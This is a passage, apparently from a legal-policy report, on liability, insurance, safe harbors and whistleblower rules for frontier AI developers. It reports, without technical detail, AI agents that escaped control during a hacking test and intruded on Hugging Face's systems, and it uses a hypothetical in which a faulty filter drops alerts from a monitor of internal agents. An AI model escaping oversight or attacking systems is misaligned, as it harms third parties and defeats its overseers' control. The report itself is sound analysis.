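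American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from a third party's crime. California made an exception in the Tarasoff case (1976), which requires psychotherapists to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report. The comparison favors OpenAI, since a chatbot company doesn't have the relationship with its users that a therapist has with patients, and it may not know whom a user intends to hurt.

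A company that helps create a danger generally owes ordinary care to the people it endangers, even without a special relationship. The plaintiffs therefore have a better case if they can show that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked. The plaintiffs could also use them to argue that OpenAI's systems had over a thousand signs of danger, though an automated refusal doesn't prove that any employee knew about them.

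British Columbia may have a harder case than the families because its losses are less direct. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. If California law applies, OpenAI will probably cite that decision against the province.

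### What could victims of the July attack claim?

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans intentional unauthorized access to computers and lets victims with at least $5,000 in losses sue. The intent requirement is an obstacle to a suit by Hugging Face over the July 2026 intrusion. Mike Masnick of Techdirt describes a general consensus that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic violated the Act when their agents escaped, in part because no human decided to break in.

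A federal appeals court considered a related question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops for users. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding is limited to the facts presented. OpenAI was running its own agents in July, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was the user, but it would still have to show that OpenAI intended the access. An instruction to pass a hacking test is probably not enough to show intent, although OpenAI's knowledge of earlier escapes would strengthen the argument.

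Negligence doesn't require intent, and there is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI was deliberately testing its agents' hacking skills, and California alleges that it missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. The main obstacle is that California generally doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial harm. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, for example, the state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income from the gas company. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could show damage to its systems or data, not only the cost of investigating.

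Customers whose datasets the agents accessed have a more personal complaint, especially if the data was private. They would still need to show real harm, such as misuse of the data or money spent to protect themselves. In other incidents, a victim who suffered physical injury would not face the problem of purely financial loss.

Another possible claim is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed applying it to frontier AI, which would make a developer liable for some harms regardless of how careful it was. No court has accepted this theory for AI, and a judge might hesitate to treat ordinary software development like blasting. The theory fits better when a developer runs a test that deliberately sets hundreds of agents to hacking.

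### Which internal documents can plaintiffs obtain?

In an ordinary injury suit, plaintiffs can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to demand relevant internal documents such as test results, incident logs, drafts of the safety framework, launch approvals and employees' messages. In California's state courts, they can usually start soon after filing. They can get far more this way than shareholders can by inspecting a company's books before a derivative suit.

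SB 53 also helps plaintiffs by requiring developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, which is longer than the two years California generally gives people to sue over an injury. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but that does not by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. A judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who may see the document.

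The company may later want to keep the evidence from the public. OpenAI tried to seal Van Rootselaar's chat logs, but on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons. According to CP24, she found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy or shown that the federal law protecting electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

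Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a safeguard failed, the company can usually withhold the message, but the engineer must still answer questions about the failure. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary engineering email doesn't make it privileged. When a message has both business and legal purposes, California courts generally look at which was dominant.

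A separate rule protects material prepared for litigation, but it has similar limits. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on a hack of the bank, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank already employed the consultant for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar report without a lawsuit. A frontier developer could likewise have to hand over any evaluation promised in its framework, because it must do the evaluation whether or not anybody sues. California also has no general privilege for a company's candid criticism of its own safety.

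Developers often add safeguards after an accident, and the law restricts how plaintiffs can use those changes as evidence. On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a post about the protections it hoped to improve. California bars plaintiffs from using later safeguards to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to add them. Plaintiffs can still use them for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that a safeguard was impossible.

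The state's rule does not apply to strict product liability, so the San Francisco plaintiffs may be able to use later safeguards as evidence of a defect. The federal rule bars that use too, so the choice of court matters. Neither rule excludes evidence of a safeguard added before the plaintiff's own injury. A safeguard that OpenAI added in September 2025 could be evidence in a suit over a death that December, including evidence of what the company already knew.

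### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles some questions that American courts are still debating. It expressly defines software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies through national laws from December 9, 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, but a later update that substantially modifies a model can bring it under the new rules.

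People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. They don't have to prove that the developer was careless. If a company builds a defective model into its own product, the model's developer may also be liable.

A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. This power is a bigger change than it would be in the United States, because many European countries have no broad system of discovery.

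Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume that a product was defective, unless the developer proves otherwise, if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

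A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. This could help someone who knows what a model did but cannot explain why.

The second presumption could connect the directive to the AI Act. A developer that neglects its duty to mitigate systemic risks may have broken a mandatory safety requirement, though courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties count. A breach of the voluntary Code of Practice would not be enough by itself. The directive also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but a developer will find that hard to argue if its own published risk assessment described the danger.

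The directive protects only individuals, so a European company in Hugging Face's position, whose servers an AI agent had attacked, would have to sue under national law without the directive's presumptions. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped more claimants prove fault, including by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and presuming causation in some cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

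## What can reduce a company's liability?

If a developer causes harm after following every disclosure law, its compliance helps its defense in most American states but does not rule out liability. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, treats compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but allows a jury to find that a careful company would have done more.

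Complying with safety rules usually doesn't settle whether a company was careful enough, because most of these rules set only a minimum. Courts occasionally treat compliance as enough when lawmakers have already considered the precaution that the plaintiff says was missing. In Ramirez v. Plough (1993), a baby suffered severe brain damage after taking aspirin whose label warned of the danger only in English, which his mother could not read. California's Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because the law required warnings in English and no other language.

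SB 53 leaves most choices of that kind to developers, so a developer that followed its own framework has shown only that it did what it decided to do. If that were a full defense, the company with the weakest framework would have the best protection. Meeting a standard that outsiders wrote and competitors also follow is much better evidence, because the company could not adjust the standard to suit itself.

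An independent audit would help prove that the company kept its promises. From 2028, an Illinois auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and sign the report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A clean report would help rebut a claim that staff ignored the framework, but not a claim that the framework was inadequate. If the report lists deviations, it could become the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

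Complete defenses are rare. For almost three decades, until 2024, Michigan barred most injury suits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved. The agency had reviewed each drug's safety data before anyone could sell it, but no American agency does the same for frontier models.

### Trading disclosure for protection

Some lawmakers have proposed a more generous arrangement called a safe harbor, which protects a company from certain claims if it meets stated conditions. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. Three later bills offered one to AI developers.

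| | Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | RISE Act (federal, 2025) | SB 813 as introduced (California, 2025) | SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | Keep a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | Publish a model card and model specification, keep them current, and tell professionals about known limitations | Obtain certification of the model from a private body designated by the Attorney General | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release |
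| **Protection** | Defense to negligence and similar claims that poor security led to a data breach | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client | Defense to claims for personal injury or property damage | No liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage |
| **Main exceptions** | Contract claims | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, and late updates that cause harm | Intentional misconduct | Harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly |
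| **Outcome** | In force | Not enacted | Enacted in 2026 without the defense | Not enacted |

Under the Ohio law, a business can use its cybersecurity program as a defense if hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue. The program must conform to a framework on the statute's list, which includes those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization. When one of these bodies revises its framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The law doesn't require businesses to have such a program, but a business that uses the defense must prove that it met the conditions.

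There is very little evidence on whether the Ohio law has improved security. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa later adopted similar laws, but that does not show that such laws prevent breaches. Courts have had few chances to apply the defense, because most data-breach suits settle and a defendant usually needs evidence to prove its program qualified. Many businesses also had good reasons to use NIST's framework before 2018, so it would be hard to isolate the law's effect.

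Ohio's model would be difficult to copy for frontier AI. Its legislature could choose from several mature standards written by outside bodies, but safety standards for frontier models are still at an early stage. A safe harbor that relied on each developer's own framework would lack the outside standards that make Ohio's defensible.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate.

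The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* calls for much more detail about a model's intended behavior than SB 53 does. Under the bill, the model specification includes the hidden instructions a model receives before a user's question, any "constitution" the developer used in training, and the guidance it gave people who rated the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

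A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material type of failure. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its medical model miscalculates children's doses. If a doctor relies on the model and a child is harmed on March 20, the developer would still be immune unless it had been reckless. If it has not updated its documents by March 31 and that failure to update leads to an injury on April 10, it would lose its immunity for that injury.

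In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and makes professionals responsible for the advice they give. The injured child's family could sue the doctor, but they might recover nothing from anyone if the doctor had used the model with reasonable care.

The RISE Act would do little to protect a developer from claims over catastrophic risk. If the developer's AI agents attacked a hospital on their own, the Act's protection would not apply, because no professional would have been using them to serve a client. The bill had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it in committee that June. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January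 3, 2027.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of SB 813 would have let private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, certify AI models. Certification would have protected anyone sued over injuries the model caused, including a business that used it, unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill.

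California's business lobby and its injury lawyers both opposed SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing, the Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's criteria were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to granting immunity at all.

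McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. This would have protected developers much less than it sounds, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It would also have had little effect on strict product liability claims. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legislature later removed the presumption as well.

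Governor Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI model caused harm. California's rule is therefore close to the ordinary one. The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, but a court would surely also want to know what the auditor found, and a plaintiff could use unfavorable findings.

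Breaching a standard identified under SB 813 does not by itself create liability. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verification organizations. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that the law would create a separate Californian regime while international standards were still developing. If the law does create a separate regime, courts elsewhere may give these audits less weight.

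### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 went furthest in reducing companies' liability. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

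The bill protected developers only when the harm was very large. Suppose a model's attack kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else, and a court would award each family $5 million. The developer would owe $495 million. If one more person died, the damages would come to $500 million, but a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) required the published protocol to contain only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and mitigation. A developer had to follow the protocol before releasing the model, but the bill did not say that a developer would lose protection if it broke its commitments after release. A developer could also qualify for protection by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had already signed, or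 by complying with a similar law in another state, and SB 53 might well have counted as one.

Gabriel Weil, who has helped draft bills that would increase developers' liability, told Munis the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law often imposes liability for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault. SB 3444 would have required victims to prove intent or recklessness, which she expected to be very hard.

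The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The audit law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 contains no such liability shield.

### Do safe harbors make developers more careful?

Supporters argue that a safe harbor gives companies a reason to do things the law does not yet require. Senator Jerry McNerney's announcement of SB 813 described voluntary standards, with legal protection as the reward for meeting them. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate Judiciary Committee that independent experts could update standards faster than a traditional agency. Reason Foundation expressed interest in the idea in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* but warned against settling too early what the rules should be and who should certify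 compliance.

A safe harbor could also encourage developers to publish a model's weaknesses, which they may hesitate to do if every admission helps someone sue them. The RISE Act would have made publication a condition of protection. But a legislature can require disclosure without offering protection, as California did in SB 53. A group opposing SB 813, which included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, made much the same point when it argued that lawmakers should regulate AI like other potentially dangerous products. The better argument for a safe harbor is that companies may disclose more in exchange for protection than the law can force them to. That works only if the conditions require detailed disclosure, which SB 3444's did not.

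The Senate Judiciary Committee's main objection was that certified companies would have little reason to do more than certification required. Suppose a certified developer is considering another safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent $30 million in expected injuries. The safeguard would save the developer $25 million if it had to pay for those injuries, but would only add $5 million to its costs if certification protected it from the claims. The developer might still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation, but it would have lost the clearest financial reason to do so.

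The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for business by lowering their standards. Companies that used certified models would have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing of a danger would make them easier to accuse of intentional harm. In the committee's example, a business notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family could not sue the business or the developer.

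Supporters can reply that certainty helps careful companies invest and buy insurance. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts already let a company argue that it met a good standard. An automatic defense makes a difference mainly when the standard was inadequate, which is when victims most need to sue. This is a strong argument against complete immunity, but it is less persuasive against a modest presumption tied to a demanding outside standard, which would give companies some predictability and still let a plaintiff prove that the standard wasn't good enough.

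One weakness of ordinary liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $20 billion faces much the same financial loss from a $50 billion disaster as from a $20 billion one. Weil has proposed requiring developers to carry insurance, partly for this reason.

### What will insurance pay for?

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for lawyers, settlements and judgments when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. It matters most in derivative suits, where Delaware lets a company pay its directors' legal expenses but not a settlement or judgment, since that money would go straight back to the company. Insurers can pay these instead, as they did in the Boeing case.

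Most directors' and officers' insurance policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but usually only once a court has finally decided that they occurred. Directors who settle therefore tend to keep their coverage, even if shareholders accused them of bad faith. In RSUI v. Murdock (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insurance for fraud. Insurance therefore makes the threat of personal liability weaker in practice than the duty of oversight suggests, at least until losses exceed the policy's limit.

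D&O insurance normally excludes claims for bodily injury and property damage, which belong under a company's general liability policy. A policy that excludes claims "for" bodily injury may still cover a shareholder suit over a fatal cyberattack, but if it excludes claims "arising out of" bodily injury, the insurer has a good argument for refusing to pay.

Insurance offers little protection against government penalties. California forbids insurers from covering fines, penalties or restitution when the Attorney General sues under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI itself would have to pay any such award in Bonta's suit. SB 53's penalties are not part of that law, but directors and officers (D&O) policies commonly exclude fines.

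Some insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and similar policies, which excludes claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI. An accounting firm might accept that exclusion in return for a lower premium, but it would remove nearly all the coverage a frontier developer needs from the policy.

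The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The disclosure laws give insurers better information for deciding what to cover and at what price. An insurer can compare one developer's framework with another's, check who inside the company can stop a release, and ask to see the unredacted text. From 2028 it could also request the Illinois audit. An insurer that charges less for better safeguards would give a developer a reason to exceed the legal minimum, which an all-or-nothing safe harbor does not. But insurers have almost no history of frontier AI losses to base prices on. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million also has no financial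 reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $50 billion.

A developer that exaggerates its safety to an insurer could lose its cover. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, an extra login check, before a ransomware attack. The company agreed to the cancellation. A developer that copies an outdated safety framework into its insurance application takes the same risk.

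### Could Washington remove the state duties?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure.

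The order does not itself cancel any state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can do that. The Justice Department can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law restricting the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that some states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act are all still law.

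Congress can replace these laws but has not agreed on how. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on model development, is still a discussion draft.

Preemption might not reduce developers' obligations. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed organization twice a year to assess whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. A new federal center could refer problems for enforcement. Illinois requires only one compliance audit a year. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. A large company may prefer one demanding national law to several weaker laws that differ from each other.

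Whether a federal law would also block injury suits depends on its wording. The RISE Act expressly overrides state claims covered by its immunity. A law that suspended only state rules aimed at AI development would probably not affect ordinary negligence law, though a company could still argue that a particular suit conflicted with federal policy. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. A developer could make a similar argument if Congress deliberately let companies choose their own safeguards. But in Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Court allowed a suit over a drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved the label. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating clearly which suits the law blocks.

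### Do disclosure laws violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require a business to state facts about its own products, but much more suspicious of laws that make it express opinions. Under Zauderer (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, a disclosure rule is generally valid if the information is factual and uncontroversial, and the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

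Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a developer that challenged SB 53. In both, the court found that a state law's reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. One case, brought by the trade group NetChoice, concerned a law that required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The other, brought by the social network X, concerned a law that required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

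SB 53 also requires companies to write about risk, and the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon is partly a matter of judgment. However, the 2024 cases concerned companies' views about what other people say online, while SB 53 concerns the physical danger of a company's own product, and each developer chooses the thresholds and methods it describes. California would probably compare the law to hazard warnings on chemicals. That comparison is imperfect, because a warning label is short and a safety framework may run to dozens of pages of analysis, but it seems closer than the one with content moderation.

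xAI has already tested a related argument. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. It claimed that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. A trade-secret claim against SB 53 would be weaker, since developers can redact their trade secrets.

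No frontier developer appears to have challenged SB 53 itself on free-speech grounds. Anthropic supported the law, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it, so a lawsuit would be awkward for either company. A successful challenge to the publication duties might still leave the ban on false statements in place, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Without those duties, people injured by a model could still sue, but they would have fewer public documents to use as evidence.

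## Whom do the whistleblower rules protect, and what do they bring to the board?

An engineer will usually notice a missing safeguard long before the directors do, and directors cannot respond to a red flag they never see. SB 53 bans retaliation against some of the employees who report such problems. It also requires large frontier developers to show their directors what employees report through an anonymous internal channel. But the Act doesn't protect contractors, or employees who take their concerns to a journalist or an outside safety group. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around October 1, 2026, reportedly for sharing confidential information with such a group.

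### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are in California's Labor Code, define a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). No court has yet interpreted that phrase. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it could cover only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk or extend to everyone who works on information security. The broader reading is possible because, under these rules, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. LawAI expects the definition to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

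For many reports the distinction doesn't matter, because an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy usually broke no law, so section 1102.5 was little help. Now a salesperson who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report it to the state and be legally protected from dismissal.

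Covered employees can also report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives expert help with a pathogen that none of the framework's tests cover. The company may have kept all its promises, so section 1102.5 might not protect a report about the model, but SB 53 would. An engineer on the advertising team who reported the same thing would probably have no protection under either law.

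Neither law covers independent contractors. LawAI points out that developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A contractor who works full-time for one developer could argue in court that they are an employee, but few people would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report.

### What can they report, and to whom?

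Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows one of these, but doesn't have to be right.

The danger category has a high threshold because it uses the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. It doesn't protect an employee who expects a model to cause 40 deaths, or one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. LawAI fears that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, since the harm from a new technology is hard to estimate. A careful employee would also look for a broken promise or a false statement to report, because it is much easier to show reasonable cause to believe that a test didn't happen than that more than 50 people might die.

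The law protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- the Attorney General, who also runs a whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Employees may report to the Attorney General without telling the company first. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not among the listed recipients, but an employee can still report a violation of law to it under section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

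A report about a danger that breaks no law might not lead to any government action. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless the company has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The public may not learn of the report, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly anonymized summary of these reports.

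### How does a concern travel from an engineer to the board?

Every large frontier developer must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every alert from the system monitoring its internal AI agents. On January 12, an engineer on the monitoring team discovers that a faulty filter has been discarding a fifth of the alerts since December. Her manager knows, but doesn't want to fix it until after a launch on February 20.

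1. **January 14.** The engineer reports the filter through the anonymous channel. Her job is to detect agents that escape control, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She describes the problem as a breach of the framework, and therefore of SB 53.
2. **By mid-February.** The company must send her an update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. It must keep doing so every month.
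3. **February 20.** The launch goes ahead. Nothing in the whistleblower rules requires the company to delay it while the investigation is open.
4. **By the end of March.** The company must share her report and its own response with its officers and directors, which it has to do at least once a quarter. If she had accused the chief technology officer of wrongdoing, the company would not have to share it with him.

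Once the directors have read the report, they know of a specific and continuing violation of law that concerns the company's central risk. Under Delaware law, that is a red flag. If the directors ordered a repair, asked what the agents did while the filter was discarding alerts, and recorded the answers, they would be well protected even if the repair failed. If they did nothing and an agent later attacked a hospital, a shareholder could argue that they had knowingly let the company break the law.

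The quarterly report fills a gap like the one at Boeing, where the main internal body for safety complaints had no link to the board. But the duty to share covers only disclosures made through the anonymous process. If the engineer had told her manager instead, SB 53 would have protected her from retaliation but not required anyone to tell the directors. Most people raise a problem with their manager first, so the board may never see many of the most useful warnings. The manager's superiors could still be liable as officers if they knew of the violation and hid it.

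The law requires the company to share the "disclosures and responses", which seems to mean more than a count. A slide that reads "monitoring concerns: 3, all closed" would give the directors almost no warning and make it harder for a shareholder to prove what the directors knew. A board that wants to learn about problems should ask for the original text of each report, without details that could identify the reporter.

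LawAI identifies several weaknesses in the channel. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only 20 people could have known about the filter. The law also doesn't specify who must run the channel, so it could be an in-house lawyer, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whom the reports might accuse. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. If the engineer sincerely reported a weak suspicion and her manager identified her, she might have no retaliation claim under SB 53.

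### What must each side prove about retaliation?

An employee who sues over retaliation must first prove that the protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the company's decision, though it doesn't have to be the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons without the report.

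Suppose the company fires the engineer in May, citing missed deadlines. Her personnel file shows two, but a colleague with four kept his job. If jurors think the company would probably have fired her anyway but have serious doubts, they should find for her, because "probably" doesn't satisfy the company's burden. In Lawson v. PPG (2022), California's Supreme Court applied the same two steps to claims under section 1102.5 and held that an employee doesn't have to prove the employer's stated reason was false.

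She can also ask for an injunction, such as an order reinstating her while the case continues. The court must issue "appropriate" relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider whether her dismissal would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The company can't suspend the injunction by appealing. These rules could matter more than damages, since a safety researcher who returns to work after three years of litigation will know little about the current models.

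Commentators disagree about whether employees can recover damages under the new section. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the section mentions attorney's fees but not back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts years of litigation over what an employee can recover. LawAI assumes that damages are available. The section preserves all other remedies, so an employee's lawyer would add claims under section 1102.5 and for wrongful dismissal, both of which allow damages. The government's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

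### Did late amendments weaken the law?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments in early September 2025 restricted the new protection to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper. A California Assembly committee analysis also lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. The newspaper could not find out who asked for the amendments. Senator Scott Wiener, the Act's author, said he couldn't recall the details.

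The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, found the narrower definition "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy was also disappointed. The governor's expert group had recommended protection for contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press found that older federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries protect contractors and cover any safety hazard, so it disputed Wiener's claim that protecting reports about lawful dangers was a new idea.

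A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger, or a skipped safety test, before anything has gone wrong. The newspaper therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that the law generally protects employees only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the definition of an incident only helps determine who is a covered employee and does not limit what that employee may report. Luskin makes a similar mistake in treating the list of incidents as a test that each concern must meet.

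Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text by saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. His argument is a reasonable one against protecting leaks to the press but a weak one against covering contractors, because SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to public authorities, and the reports to authorities are exempt from public records requests. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a skipped test exposes no more secrets than an employee who does the same. LawAI offers the better defense that people responsible for handling safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports about danger. Even so, the law could protect more people and let investigators reject bad reports.

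### How do other laws compare?

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Covered employees | Violations of the Act; catastrophic dangers | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered employees who can investigate |
| **California Labor Code, section 1102.5** | All employees | Violations of any law | Government agencies, superiors, employees who can investigate |
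| **Illinois Whistleblower Act** | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to health or safety | Public authorities, superiors |
| **New York Labor Law, section 740** | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies, including legislatures; supervisors |
| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, and relatives who could suffer retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
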